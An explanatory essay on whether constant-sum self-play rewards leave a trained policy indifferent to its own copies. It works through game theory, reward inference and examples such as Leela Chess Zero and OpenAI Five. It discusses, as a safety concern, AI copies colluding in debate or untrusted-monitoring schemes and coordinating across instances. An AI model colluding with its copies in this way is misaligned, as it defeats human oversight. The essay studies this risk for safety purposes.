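# Does a constant-sum reward make a self-play policy indifferent to its copies?

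## Constant-sum self-play and what indifference to a copy means

Self-play trains an artificial agent by having it play against copies or past versions of itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The program is usually a neural network, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Self-play goes back at least to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) describes its use in Go, chess, poker and video games, where it produced strategies beyond human expertise. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots.

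In most of these games, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so training on them never rewards a network for helping its copy. Some people who work on AI safety think this kind of self-play might produce agents that don't care how their copies fare, which would be useful. Whether it would depends on what the training does to the network and on what it would mean for a network not to care.

### One network in both seats

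In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a miniature poker with three cards. A single network plays both sides, taking turns until the game ends, and a short instruction at the start tells it which player it is. Each side is a copy of the other, where a copy means another running instance of the same network, with the same weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a recent version of them. Reward comes only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

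The training algorithm then goes back over the moves. For each one it works out which small shift in the weights would make that move more probable, and multiplies the shift by the final reward of the seat that made the move. With R₀ and R₁ for the rewards of the two seats, the update is

(sum over seat 0's moves of R₀ · ∇log π(move)) + (sum over seat 1's moves of R₁ · ∇log π(move)),

where π(move) is the probability that the policy gave to the move and ∇log π(move) is the shift that would raise it. Suppose seat 0 wins. Its moves carry a factor of 1 and become more likely; seat 1's moves carry a factor of −1 and become less likely. Both changes land on the same weights, but the opening instruction tells the network which seat it occupies, so it can learn to play the two seats differently. The algorithm never credits a move with the other seat's reward.

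Some games favour one seat, so a raw score partly reflects which seat a player had. Liu and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the running average for each seat in each game from that seat's reward. If the first player at tic-tac-toe has averaged 0.4, a draw counts as −0.4 for the first player and 0.4 for the second. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes the same correction for language models that play both roles.

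The two seats' rewards must be kept separate for the model to learn. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* that learning fails when the algorithm scores the same output as if it had come from both players and pools the two scores. The output earns r in one seat and −r in the other, and both rewards multiply the same change in the weights, so the changes cancel and the network learns nothing about the game. Nie and colleagues avoided this by replacing the contest with a task in which the model proposes a strategy for each player and is rewarded for how close the pair comes to the game's solution.

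### Rewards that add up to the same number

A reward scheme is constant-sum if the two players' rewards add up to the same number however the game turns out. Rock-paper-scissors is constant-sum if a win gives a reward of 2, a tie 1 and a loss 0. The row player's reward comes first in the table.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Paper** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
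| **Scissors** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two rewards in every cell add up to 2. Subtracting 1 from every entry makes a win worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, which is the zero-sum version that Murphy (2025) gives in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field. More generally, if the rewards add up to c in every outcome, subtracting c/2 from each player's reward makes them add up to zero. No decision changes, because every option loses the same amount. Here, two strategies that averaged 1.2 and 0.9 against some opponent now average 0.2 and −0.1, so the gap between them is still 0.3. "Constant-sum" and "zero-sum" are therefore interchangeable in most of what follows, provided the total is constant over the whole game. Giving both players a point for every turn would break this condition, since the total would grow with the length of the game.

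The prisoner's dilemma allows a shared gain that a constant-sum game rules out. In Murphy's version, two prisoners are questioned separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both betray, they serve three each. If only one betrays, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. The totals are two, six and five years, so the sum is not constant, and both prisoners do better if both stay silent than if both betray. In a constant-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the two cannot both get more reward by cooperating.

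A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with a chance of one third for each throw. Every strategy earns the same on average against an opponent who does this, so neither player has a reason to change. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray, although both would do better if both stayed silent.

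Self-play does not always reach an equilibrium. Murphy reports a proof that it converges in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as chess and Go. In games with hidden information, such as poker, the policy can cycle, with each new version beating the last but losing to an older one. Researchers measure how far a policy is from equilibrium by its exploitability, which is roughly what an opponent playing the best reply could win. In rock-paper-scissors on the zero-sum scale, a policy that always throws rock has an exploitability of 1, and the random policy has 0.

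### Episodes and myopic agents

An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up reward for one update. In self-play, it is normally a single game. When the game ends, a new one starts from a fresh position, and the agent typically resets its internal state too.

"Myopic" has two meanings here. In textbooks, each later reward is often multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Murphy calls an agent with a discount factor of 0 completely myopic, because it pursues only the immediate reward. Such an agent would learn nothing from its opening moves in Liu and colleagues' games, which give a reward only at the end. Writers on AI safety usually use the word more loosely. The essay *Non-myopia stories* calls a model myopic if it optimizes only for what happens in the current training episode. A chess agent that is myopic in this sense will give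 up a queen on move ten to win on move forty, but it will not choose any move to help it in the next game. From here on, the word has only this second meaning.

Myopia is separate from how an agent regards its copies. An agent that cares only about the current game might still want the copy it is playing against to do well in it, and an agent might make long-term plans for itself while being indifferent to its copies.

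### Three attitudes to a copy

The reward is the number that the training process uses to update the network, while a motive is whatever the trained network actually pursues. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat a motivation as something that votes for the actions it believes will lead to a given result. They offer this as a model for predicting what an AI will do and don't claim that the network contains anything like a desire. Here, "caring" and "wanting" are shorthand for motives in that sense.

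A player may want its copy to lose, not care how it does, or want it to do well. The opponent weight w describes all three attitudes by measuring how much the player values a point for its opponent relative to a point for itself. A player with w = −0.5 would give up as much as half a point of its own to lower the copy's score by one point, while a player with w = 0.5 would give up the same amount to raise it by one point. A player with w = 0 is indifferent to the copy and cares about the copy's result only insofar as it affects its own.

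Suppose that after a game's rewards are settled, the player finds a switch that gives its copy an extra point without changing the player's own reward. A player with a positive w presses it, and a player with a negative w does not. An indifferent player has no preference.

A player that is indifferent to its copy can still compete hard against it. If the copy throws rock too often, the player answers with paper, because paper earns a reward of 2. The copy ends up with 0, but the player would have made the same throw against a machine that threw rock at the same rate. Murphy's account of self-play treats the other player as part of the environment, like the dice in backgammon, so training becomes an ordinary single-agent problem. The indifferent player may study its copy's habits closely, since its own reward depends on them. Even if two copies compete hard in game after game, this is no evidence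 that either wants the other to lose, because the rules of the game already set them against each other.

The difference between the three attitudes matters to safety researchers because several plans for supervising AI have one copy check or oppose another. In AI safety via debate, two systems argue against each other in front of a judge. *Non-myopia stories* warns that a series of such debates resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which systems that care about more than one episode could cooperate instead of exposing each other's errors. Other plans have one instance of an untrusted model monitor another, and *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) notes that such schemes must guard against collusion between the two. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that AIs that begin deployment selfish and unambitious may later coordinate through shared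 context or other channels between instances. Part of the appeal of zero-sum reward is that, if training could reliably make copies indifferent to one another, a monitor would at least have no fondness for the copy it watched.

### The inference and the doubt

There is a strong case for expecting the trained network to be indifferent to its copy. The update weights each seat's moves by that seat's own reward, and under a constant-sum reward, any move that raises the copy's expected result lowers the player's own by the same amount. Training would therefore push against a tendency to help the copy whenever it lost the player points. This could happen often, because the copy is in every game, and Liu and colleagues' runs, at 400 steps of 128 samples each, come to 51,200 samples of play.

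People reason the same way about time. A commenter on *Non-myopia stories* asks why a model would care what happens after an episode if it gets no reward for what happens then. The commenter suspects this is why many machine-learning researchers doubt warnings about deceptive AI.

Reward constrains which behaviour training reinforces, but it does not settle which motives the network acquires. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that nothing guarantees the reward itself becomes the agent's goal. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that reinforcement learning strengthens whichever internal patterns produced the rewarded actions, and that several quite different motives can produce the same best-rewarded actions. Which of them a network ends up with then depends on other things, such as which is simpler to represent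 and what the network had learned before reinforcement learning began. Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concludes that networks that behave identically in training can behave radically differently in deployment.

Measurements on OpenAI's o3 suggest that a model's motive can shift during reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took several snapshots from an o3 training run, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader, the program that scores answers, rewards a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The more each copy favoured the style it had been taught the grader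 rewards, the wider the gap between their behaviour, and the more the model was pursuing what it believed the grader rewards. This gap tended to widen from the early snapshots to the late ones. That is mildly encouraging for the question of copies, since a network that pursued only its own seat's reward would be indifferent to the other seat. But the run was not a contest between copies, and the method tests deference to a grader, not regard for an opponent.

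*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins in a training environment where coins are the only gold things. The model may learn to want gold coins or to want gold things in general, and the two goals do equally well in training. In a place with few coins and many gold cupcakes, only a model with the second goal goes for the cupcakes. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a trained agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one that earned it reward. Constant-sum games leave a similar doubt about how a policy would treat its copy. A player never gets the chance to give its copy a point without losing one itself, so training never reinforces or discourages what the network would do with that chance.

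## What play in a constant-sum game reveals about motives

Some short algebra shows how much a constant-sum game hides about a player's motives. Write u₁ for the player's own reward, u₂ for its copy's and w for the opponent weight, so that the player tries to make u₁ + w·u₂ as large as possible. If the two rewards always add up to c, then u₂ = c − u₁, and

u₁ + w·u₂ = u₁ + w·(c − u₁) = (1 − w)·u₁ + w·c.

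The term w·c is the same however the game ends, so it cannot affect any choice. The rest of the objective is the player's own reward multiplied by 1 − w. If w is below 1, this factor is positive, and the player ranks outcomes as a selfish player does. If w is 1, the factor is zero and every outcome is equally good. If w is above 1, the factor is negative and the player tries to lose.

Suppose a player and its copy are splitting ten points. Option A gives the player 7 and the copy 3, and option B gives the player 4 and the copy 6.

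| Opponent weight w | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 4 − 6 = −2 | A |
| 0 | 7 | 4 | A |
| 0.5 | 7 + 1.5 = 8.5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | A |
| 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 | either |
| 1.5 | 7 + 4.5 = 11.5 | 4 + 9 = 13 | B |

A player that wants its copy to lose chooses A, and so does a player that would give up half a point to raise its copy's score by one. As w, the weight a player puts on its copy's score, rises, the gap between the value of A and that of the other action shrinks from 6 to 3 to 1.5, but A has the higher value until w reaches 1.

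The same holds for games with chance, bluffing and many moves, because the algebra applies to average rewards as well as single outcomes. It also holds against any opponent. If one copy has a weight of 0.3 and the other a weight of −0.8, each has the same best replies as a selfish player, so the pair has the same Nash equilibria as two selfish players. A network's weight, if below 1, therefore can't be inferred from how often it bluffs at poker.

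The idea of weighting another person's payoff is much older than self-play. Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017), in *Empathy in Bimatrix Games*, trace it to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in the 1880s described a person maximizing λ times their own payoff plus 1 − λ times the other person's, with λ between 0 and 1. Dividing by λ gives the opponent weight, w = (1 − λ)/λ, so λ = 2/3 corresponds to w = 0.5. Powers and colleagues also allow negative weights on the other player's payoff, which they call partial spite, and on a player's own payoff. In a constant-sum game, a player's choices may not reveal even a negative weight on its own payoff. For example, a player with a weight of −0.5 on its own points and −1 on its copy's values option A at −6.5 and option B at −8, so it chooses A, as the other players do.

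The result depends on the motive being a weighted sum of the two rewards. Some economic models include people who dislike unequal outcomes, and a strong enough dislike would change how they play a constant-sum game. Suppose a player subtracts 0.6 points for every point of difference between the two scores. A 7–3 split is then worth 7 − 2.4 = 4.6 to it and an even split is worth 5, so it prefers the even split. Such a player would steer towards draws at tic-tac-toe. Draws earn less reward than wins, so training would push against this motive, whereas a player with w = 0.5 already makes the moves that training reinforces.

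### Trades at other rates

In a constant-sum game, the player loses exactly one point for each point its copy gains. If w is the weight the player puts on the copy's points relative to its own, the player will give up points to the copy only if w is above 1. Play can therefore show little more than whether w is above or below 1. Learning more about w requires a trade at a different rate.

Suppose the player can give up 1 point so that its copy gains 3. If w is the weight the player puts on its copy's points relative to its own, accepting changes the value of the outcome by −1 + 3w, which is positive only if w is above 1/3. A selfish player refuses and a player with w = 0.5 accepts. The offer is therefore a distinguishing game, a situation in which two candidate motives lead to different actions. It is not constant-sum, because accepting raises the total by 2.

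More generally, giving up a points so that the copy gains b is worthwhile if w is above a/b. A series of offers can therefore narrow down the weight. A player that gives up 1 point for its copy to gain 3, but not for its copy to gain 2, has a weight between 1/3 and 1/2. Offers can also reveal spite, since only a player with a weight below −1/3 gives up 1 point to make its copy lose 3.

The prisoner's dilemma also offers a trade, but its terms depend on what the other prisoner does. In Murphy's version, staying silent when the partner is silent adds one year to the player's sentence and takes four off the partner's, which is worthwhile if w is above 1/4. When the partner betrays, silence adds two years to the player's sentence and takes three off the partner's, so w has to be above 2/3. Powers and colleagues prove the general form of the lower threshold: betrayal stops being the best reply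 to cooperation once w exceeds what the betrayer gains divided by what the partner loses.

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) gives both thresholds for prisoner's dilemmas in general. According to its proposition, a player's choice depends on its partner's altruism. This holds for the probabilities in an equilibrium where both players randomize, but the paper's payoffs imply that a player's best reply to a given action depends on that player's own altruism.

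The prisoner's dilemma is a less reliable test of motives than the gift game. A prisoner with w = 0.5 stays silent if it expects silence and betrays if it expects betrayal, so its choice depends on its beliefs as well as its weight. A selfish player might also stay silent if it expected its copy to make the same choice. The gift game avoids this complication because the copy makes no choice.

### Payoffs that the other player controls

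Two things leave best replies unchanged: opponent weights, and any payoff that depends only on what the opponent does. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) calls two games strategically equivalent if, holding the other players' strategies fixed, every player's payoff differences between its own strategies are the same in both. This happens exactly when the games differ by a "non-strategic" term, a payoff that the player receiving it cannot influence.

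In rock-paper-scissors with 2 points for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss, giving a player 5 extra points whenever its copy throws paper does not change the player's best reply to any throw. Against paper, the player now gets 5 for rock, 6 for paper and 7 for scissors instead of 0, 1 and 2, so scissors is still best by the same margin. A network could therefore value its copy throwing paper this much without changing its own throws.

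Hwang and Rey-Bellet's definition of strategic equivalence is stricter than the result about opponent weights requires. A weight of 0.5 on the opponent's payoff halves every payoff difference, so the player's effective game has the same best replies as the original but is not strategically equivalent to it under their definition.

Some games that look cooperative are strategically equivalent to zero-sum games. Suppose two players each decide simultaneously whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both get 2 points if both give and 0 if neither does, yet each does better by keeping its point whatever the other does. The gift a player receives depends only on the other's choice, so reducing it from 3 points to 1 doesn't change a selfish player's best choice. With a gift of 1, one player's loss is the other's gain, so the game is zero-sum.

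That equivalence holds only for selfish players. A player with w = 0.5 keeps its point in the zero-sum version but gives it away when the gift is worth 3. The receiver's actions don't affect the gift, but the giver controls whether it arrives. Adding a payoff term that only the other player controls to a constant-sum game leaves a selfish player's best replies unchanged but can change an altruistic player's, so it can be used to test for altruism.

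Contests are a less artificial case. In Hwang and Rey-Bellet's version, players exert effort to raise their chance of winning a prize worth v, and each bears the cost of its own effort. The total payoff is not constant, because effort uses up value, but the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one. If p is the player's chance of winning, a player that puts weight w on its copy's payoff maximizes (1 − w)·p·v minus the cost of its effort, plus terms it does not control. With w = 0.5 and a prize of 10, it exerts as much effort as a selfish player would for a prize of 5. A self-play reward that penalized each side for the length of its reasoning would have this structure. Even there, an observer could not tell from low effort whether the player valued its copy's winning or found effort twice as costly.

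### Rewards made from score differences

Designers can also make a constant-sum reward out of a game whose points are not constant-sum. If each player cares only about their lead over the other (u₁ − u₂ for player 1), the two leads always add up to zero. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that this turns any two-player game into a zero-sum one. In terms of points, each player then has an opponent weight of −1.

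So it matters whether the weight a player gives its copy is measured in points or in reward. Suppose one move leads to scores of 5 for the player and 4 for its copy, and another leads to scores of 3 and 1. A reward based on the lead reinforces the second move, which gives a lead of 2 instead of 1, although the player scores 2 fewer points and its copy 3 fewer. A network that pursued this reward and was indifferent to its copy's reward would still act spitefully with respect to its copy's points. Rewarding only wins and losses has a similar effect, since a player that cares only about winning would give up points to stay ahead. In these games, unlike in games whose points are constant-sum, the training reward favours one weight on the copy's points over others.

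A player may also carry a rule over from zero-sum games without placing any particular weight on the other player's reward. Hargreaves Heap and Seven study two such rules. Maximin picks the strategy with the best worst-case result for the player, while minimax picks the strategy that keeps the opponent's best result as low as possible. In two-player zero-sum games the rules are equivalent, and both produce equilibrium play. In other games they can lead to different choices. If one option guarantees the player 3 and its copy 5, and another guarantees them 2 and 1, maximin chooses the first and minimax the second.

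Hargreaves Heap and Seven also show that in some games two maximin players both do better than they would in any Nash equilibrium. This can happen whenever both players have at least two actions and one of them has at least three. If two copies of a network kept using a maximin rule in such a game, they might look cooperative even though neither gave any weight to the other's payoff.

### The trace that noise leaves

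So far the player has always taken the option it values most. Real players make mistakes, and networks usually choose at random with probabilities that favour better options. A common model is the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(value/τ). The higher the noise level τ, also called the temperature, the more often the player picks an option it values less.

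In the ten-point example, a selfish player with τ = 1 values A at 3 points more than B and chooses it about 95% of the time. With w = 0.5, the gap is only 1.5 points and the player chooses A about 82% of the time. With w = −1, the gap is 6 points and the player chooses A 99.8% of the time. Altruism therefore shows up in constant-sum play as more frequent mistakes.

An observer can't infer the weight from this trace, though, because a selfish player with τ = 2 also chooses A 82% of the time. In general, a player with weight w and noise τ behaves exactly like a selfish player with noise τ/(1 − w). *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) analyses a broader form of this problem in zero-sum games with softmax players. Multiplying all the payoffs and the noise level by the same number leaves behaviour unchanged, so a player with small payoffs and low noise can behave the same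 as one with large payoffs and high noise.

Virk and colleagues show that an observer who knows the overall size of the payoffs can recover both the payoffs and the noise if the observed play gives enough independent equations for the unknown payoffs and is not uniformly random. Rock-paper-scissors fails the second condition because players at equilibrium choose each throw a third of the time at every noise level. If the observer assumes the wrong size, the estimated noise is off by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the payoffs are still correct.

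Estimating the weight w that a player puts on its opponent's payoff requires knowing the scale on which the player values outcomes. The game's payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss don't provide that scale, because a player with w = 0.5 cares only half as much about the difference between winning and losing as a player with w = 0. An independent measure of the noise in the player's choices would help. Suppose the same player chooses between (7, 3) and (4, 3), where the copy gets 3 either way. With noise τ = 1, it takes the larger amount 95% of the time, whatever its weight. If it then takes A over B only 82% of the time, the drop implies w = 0.5.

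The calculation assumes that the player is equally noisy in both choices. This is doubtful for a trained network, because self-play makes its choices less noisy in the games it practises and may have less effect in an unfamiliar one. The total reward in the extra choice also varies, from 10 to 7, so the measurement again relies on a choice outside the constant-sum game.

### Inferring rewards from observed play

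Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. Several rewards usually fit the same behaviour, even with a single agent. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. The ambiguity grows with several agents.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study all the rewards under which an observed pair of strategies would be a Nash equilibrium. They assume that the players are at an equilibrium and that each may have any reward function. Their running example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare and catch a stag only together. An observer who sees both hunt stag can infer only that neither would gain by being the only one to switch to hare. The rewards when both choose hare, and the reward for hunting stag alone, could be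 any number.

One set of payoffs that they list as fitting the observation gives both hunters 2 if both choose stag, 0 if they choose differently and −1 if both choose hare. The hunters' payoffs are always identical, so their interests coincide completely. A zero-sum game in which both hunters get 0 when they choose alike, and the stag hunter gets 1 and the hare hunter −1 when they differ, fits equally well. In both games, neither hunter gains by switching from stag to hare, so the same observed behaviour is compatible with complete agreement and with complete conflict.

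Noise in players' choices narrows the range of payoffs that could explain them. Freihaut and Ramponi also work through a stag hunt with symmetric payoffs, in which the hunters use softmax choice with known, different noise levels. The true payoffs are 3 each for a shared stag, 1 each for two hares and 0 otherwise. The hunters choose stag 78% and 89% of the time, and from these frequencies an observer can work out that stag beats hare by about 3 against a stag hunter, and that hare beats stag by about 1 against a hare hunter. The absolute payoffs remain unknown because adding any amount that depends only on the partner's choice would leave these differences unchanged, which is strategic equivalence again.

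In larger games, even the differences between rewards usually can't be recovered from play. A player's choices depend on the reward for each action averaged over what the opponent does, so they reveal only that average. Freihaut and Ramponi show that assuming the game is zero-sum does not generally solve this problem. They can recover the rewards up to a constant if the game is zero-sum and each reward is also the sum of two parts, one for each player's action. This excludes rock-paper-scissors, where the value of a throw depends entirely on the opponent's throw.

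Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, recover unique payoffs under different assumptions. They assume that the game is zero-sum, the noise level is known and the payoffs are a weighted combination of known features. If the players have m and n actions, equilibrium play gives m + n − 2 equations, and the payoffs are unique only if these equations determine every weight. Rock-paper-scissors gives four equations, too few to determine nine unconstrained payoffs. The method also cannot show whether a player gives weight to its opponent's payoff, because it assumes that the players' interests are opposed.

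More data does not necessarily help. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who replies with softmax noise. The follower's reward is again a weighted combination of known features. The paper proves that in some games, however many replies to one fixed strategy the leader observes, no method can guarantee, with probability above one half, that the strategy it recommends will come within a certain distance of the best one. That distance depends only on the follower's noise level.

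Suppose the leader plays left half the time and right half the time. One of the follower's actions might earn 4 against left and 0 against right, or 2 against both. It averages 2 either way, so the follower uses it equally often in both cases, and even a million observations would not show which case holds. If the leader switches to always playing right, the action earns 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the follower's replies will differ.

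As a remedy, Bergerault and colleagues propose that the leader vary its strategy, choosing the most informative variations. With enough observations, the loss from the remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number, so four times as many observations halve it. They tested the method on a simulated wildlife reserve in which a patrol learns what poachers want. The method did about as well as, or better than, methods that learned from play at a fixed equilibrium.

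The theorem shows that bad cases exist, not that every game is one. It applies to self-play because two finished copies playing each other are a fixed pair of strategies. During training the copy changes from one version to the next, which provides some of the variety that Bergerault and colleagues recommend. But this variety alone does not help identify the opponent weight w, because the player's choices in a constant-sum game depend on w only through (1 − w)/τ, whatever the copy does. Changing the opponent can reveal how the player values rock relative to scissors, but separating the weight w from the noise τ requires different payoffs or a separate measure of the noise.

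In other kinds of games, observers can recover such weights. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model each agent as valuing its own reward plus a weight times the average reward of the others. They prove that watching one group leaves the rewards ambiguous even if the observer already knows the weights. Watching the same agents in several groups, such as the three possible pairs of three agents in a two-player game, can remove the ambiguity, up to a constant, if the groups behave differently enough. In experiments on randomly generated games and a cooking game with antisocial chefs, they recovered both the rewards and the weights accurately.

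An agent's behaviour can reveal its motives when it meets partners whose rewards differ, because it shows how much those differences matter to the agent. Constant-sum self-play offers very little of this variation, since the partner is the same network and its reward is always a constant minus the player's own.

All these theorems concern what an observer can infer about players who already choose well, with or without some noise. They do not show that training gives a network any particular weight w, and they give no reason to expect a positive one. A network that won every game it could would be equally consistent with w = 0, w = 0.9 and w = −1. The theorems do not rule out learning the weight from the network's choices in other games or from its internals, and they do not establish which goals the training updates remove.

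## Which unrewarded goals constant-sum training leaves in place

Training can change a network's goals only through the moves the network makes. A network may pick up a goal besides its own reward, such as making the game longer. Self-play leaves that goal in place if the network never departs from the behaviour the goal produces, or if doing so never earns it more reward.

Numbers make the rule more precise. Take a policy that uses the softmax rule to choose between its usual move and a deviation. Let p be the probability that it tries the deviation, and g the extra reward the deviation earns on average. Each update then shifts the policy towards the deviation by an average amount proportional to p(1 − p)·g. The factor p appears because the algorithm adjusts only moves that occur in the games it has sampled, and the factor 1 − p because a policy that already prefers the deviation has little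 left to learn. With rewards of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, some typical values are:

| The deviation | p | g | p(1 − p)·g |
|---|---|---|---|
| turns a sure loss into a sure win, often tried | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| turns a sure loss into a sure win, rarely tried | 0.001 | 2 | 0.002 |
| avoids a 0.1% risk of losing, often tried | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| never affects the result, often tried | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

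The policy learns 250 times more slowly from a decisive improvement it rarely tries than from one it tries half the time. This is slightly more complicated in real networks, which use the same weights for every position, so an update from one position can change play in others.

The g in the rule counts the reward used in training, which may differ from winning. OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by self-play and beat the world champions in 2019, also earned reward for things like gold and damage to buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that setting one block of 128 learned numbers to zero made the network win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. The developers believe that training had missed this improvement because the reward stayed about the same.

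Some pressures act even when g is zero. Many training algorithms include an entropy bonus, a small term that favours random choices so that the policy keeps exploring. It pushes equally good moves towards equal probabilities, so it would slowly weaken a steady preference between them. Chance also makes such preferences drift, and neither pressure depends on how the copy fares.

### Prolonging a won game

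A shared goal is something both players can get more of at once. The simplest example is a longer game, because every extra round for one player is an extra round for the other, even if the reward for winning is constant-sum.

Consider a player that could win now for certain. If it plays one more round, and that round carries a 0.1% risk of losing the game, its expected reward is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−1) = 0.998, so the delay costs 0.002. If the extra round carries no risk but training applies a discount factor of 0.99 per round, the win is worth 0.99 and the delay costs 1%. The costs grow with the length of the delay:

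| Extra rounds | Value of the win with a 0.1% risk per round | Value of the win with a discount of 0.99 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.980 | 0.904 |
| 50 | 0.902 | 0.605 |

In the first case, a player that valued each extra round at more than 0.002 would stall, and training would discourage this only weakly. Stalling for one round loses one game in 1,000, so after 500 such games there is still a 61% chance that the player has never lost one that way. Until it does, slow wins reinforce stalling as much as quick wins reinforce finishing. If stalling carries no risk and rewards aren't discounted, training doesn't discourage it at all.

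Chess programs do stall in won games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learns to predict the final result of each game (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, 2026), so a win in 20 moves counts the same in training as a win in 120. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, had a habit of "shuffling" its pieces when it was winning. In *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020), its developers announced a new network output, the moves-left head, which predicts how much longer the game will last. They hoped the search would use it to take the shorter route to a win. In a forum thread, *Lc0 Game Length*, one user wrote that the new output didn't seem to add playing strength but did reduce the program's "trolling" in endgames. That is only one user's impression, but we would expect it if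 the delays had almost no effect on the program's results.

Leela can keep a win very reliably without winning quickly. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared its moves with tables of perfect play for chess endings with three or four pieces. With 400 simulated continuations per move, a strong version made no mistakes in the three-piece endings and 46 in almost 1.6 million positions of queen against rook. Haque and colleagues counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, so a slow win was as good as a fast one. They left for later work how often the program keeps a win but moves further from checkmate, and whether this would run into the fifty-move rule. That rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so in chess, stalling for too long can turn a win into a draw.

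None of this shows that Leela had a goal of playing on. A program that rates every winning move the same does not favor the one that mates soonest, and arbitrary choices among winning moves rarely lead straight to mate. One of the solvers that Boige and colleagues use as referees, the one for the board game Hex, likewise identifies which moves win and which lose but does not rank moves with the same outcome, and it plays arbitrarily when every move loses.

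A losing player has selfish reasons to delay. In the example above, the extra round that lowers the winner's expected reward by 0.002 gives the loser a 0.1% chance of rescuing the game, which raises its expected reward from −1 to −0.998. A discount adds a second reason, because it shrinks a distant loss just as it shrinks a distant win. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, a player that will lose on its opponent's next turn has an expected reward of −0.99, which rises to −0.91 if it can hold out for another eight turns. Boige and colleagues' Connect Four solver, which does count moves, takes the quickest win and puts off a forced loss.

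Long games are therefore poor evidence that the players want long games. Under a discount, a losing player gains by stalling, but a winning player gives up reward, so only a mistake or some other motive would explain why a winner stalls. How much reward the winner gives up depends on the discount, which varies a great deal. In a small-scale version of the Dota 2 training, the usual setting reduced a reward's value by about 28% for each minute of delay. When the developers rewarded only wins and losses, they weakened the discount so much that a minute's delay reduced a reward's value by less than 2%.

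### Habits that two copies share

Two copies can also avoid hurting each other without having any goal to do so. They may just have a shared habit, meaning a way of playing that both have because they share weights. For example, in a game where players can raid each other's bases, raids might fail early in training, so the policy learns to avoid them. Later, a raid would win 60% of games instead of 50%, which makes g equal to 0.2. But if the policy now raids only once in 10,000 games, p(1 − p)·g is about 0.00002, and training barely changes the policy. The copy doesn't raid either, so the network never learns a defence. An observer would see two players leave each other's bases alone in game after game, as if they had agreed to.

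OpenAI Five had this problem with Roshan, a powerful creature that belongs to neither team. At first the agents were too weak to kill it, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned never to go near it. The prize for killing Roshan carried a reward of 5, the same as for winning the game, before a reduction for events late in a match. Even a g that large has no effect while p is close to zero. To address this, the developers randomized Roshan's health during training, so that the agents sometimes found it weak enough to kill. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar problem with new actions: the agent might quickly learn never to use one, and so miss the few situations where it helped.

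Sklar, Blair and Pollack, who worked on software tutors that learn alongside their students, warn that such joint learning can fail because the participants collude. The copies in the raiding example have no agreement, although "collude" suggests one. Each would gain by raiding but doesn't find that out.

If two copies of a Pong program rally forever, or two copies of a language model keep drawing, the cause could be a shared goal or a shared habit. A change of circumstances can separate the two. If the ball speeds up until the old way of rallying fails, players whose goal is a long game should look for another way to keep it going, while players with a habit will carry on as before and the rally will end. A new opponent can help too. One that raids will beat two players that habitually don't, until training teaches them to defend, and its success shows that nothing in the game favoured their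 not raiding.

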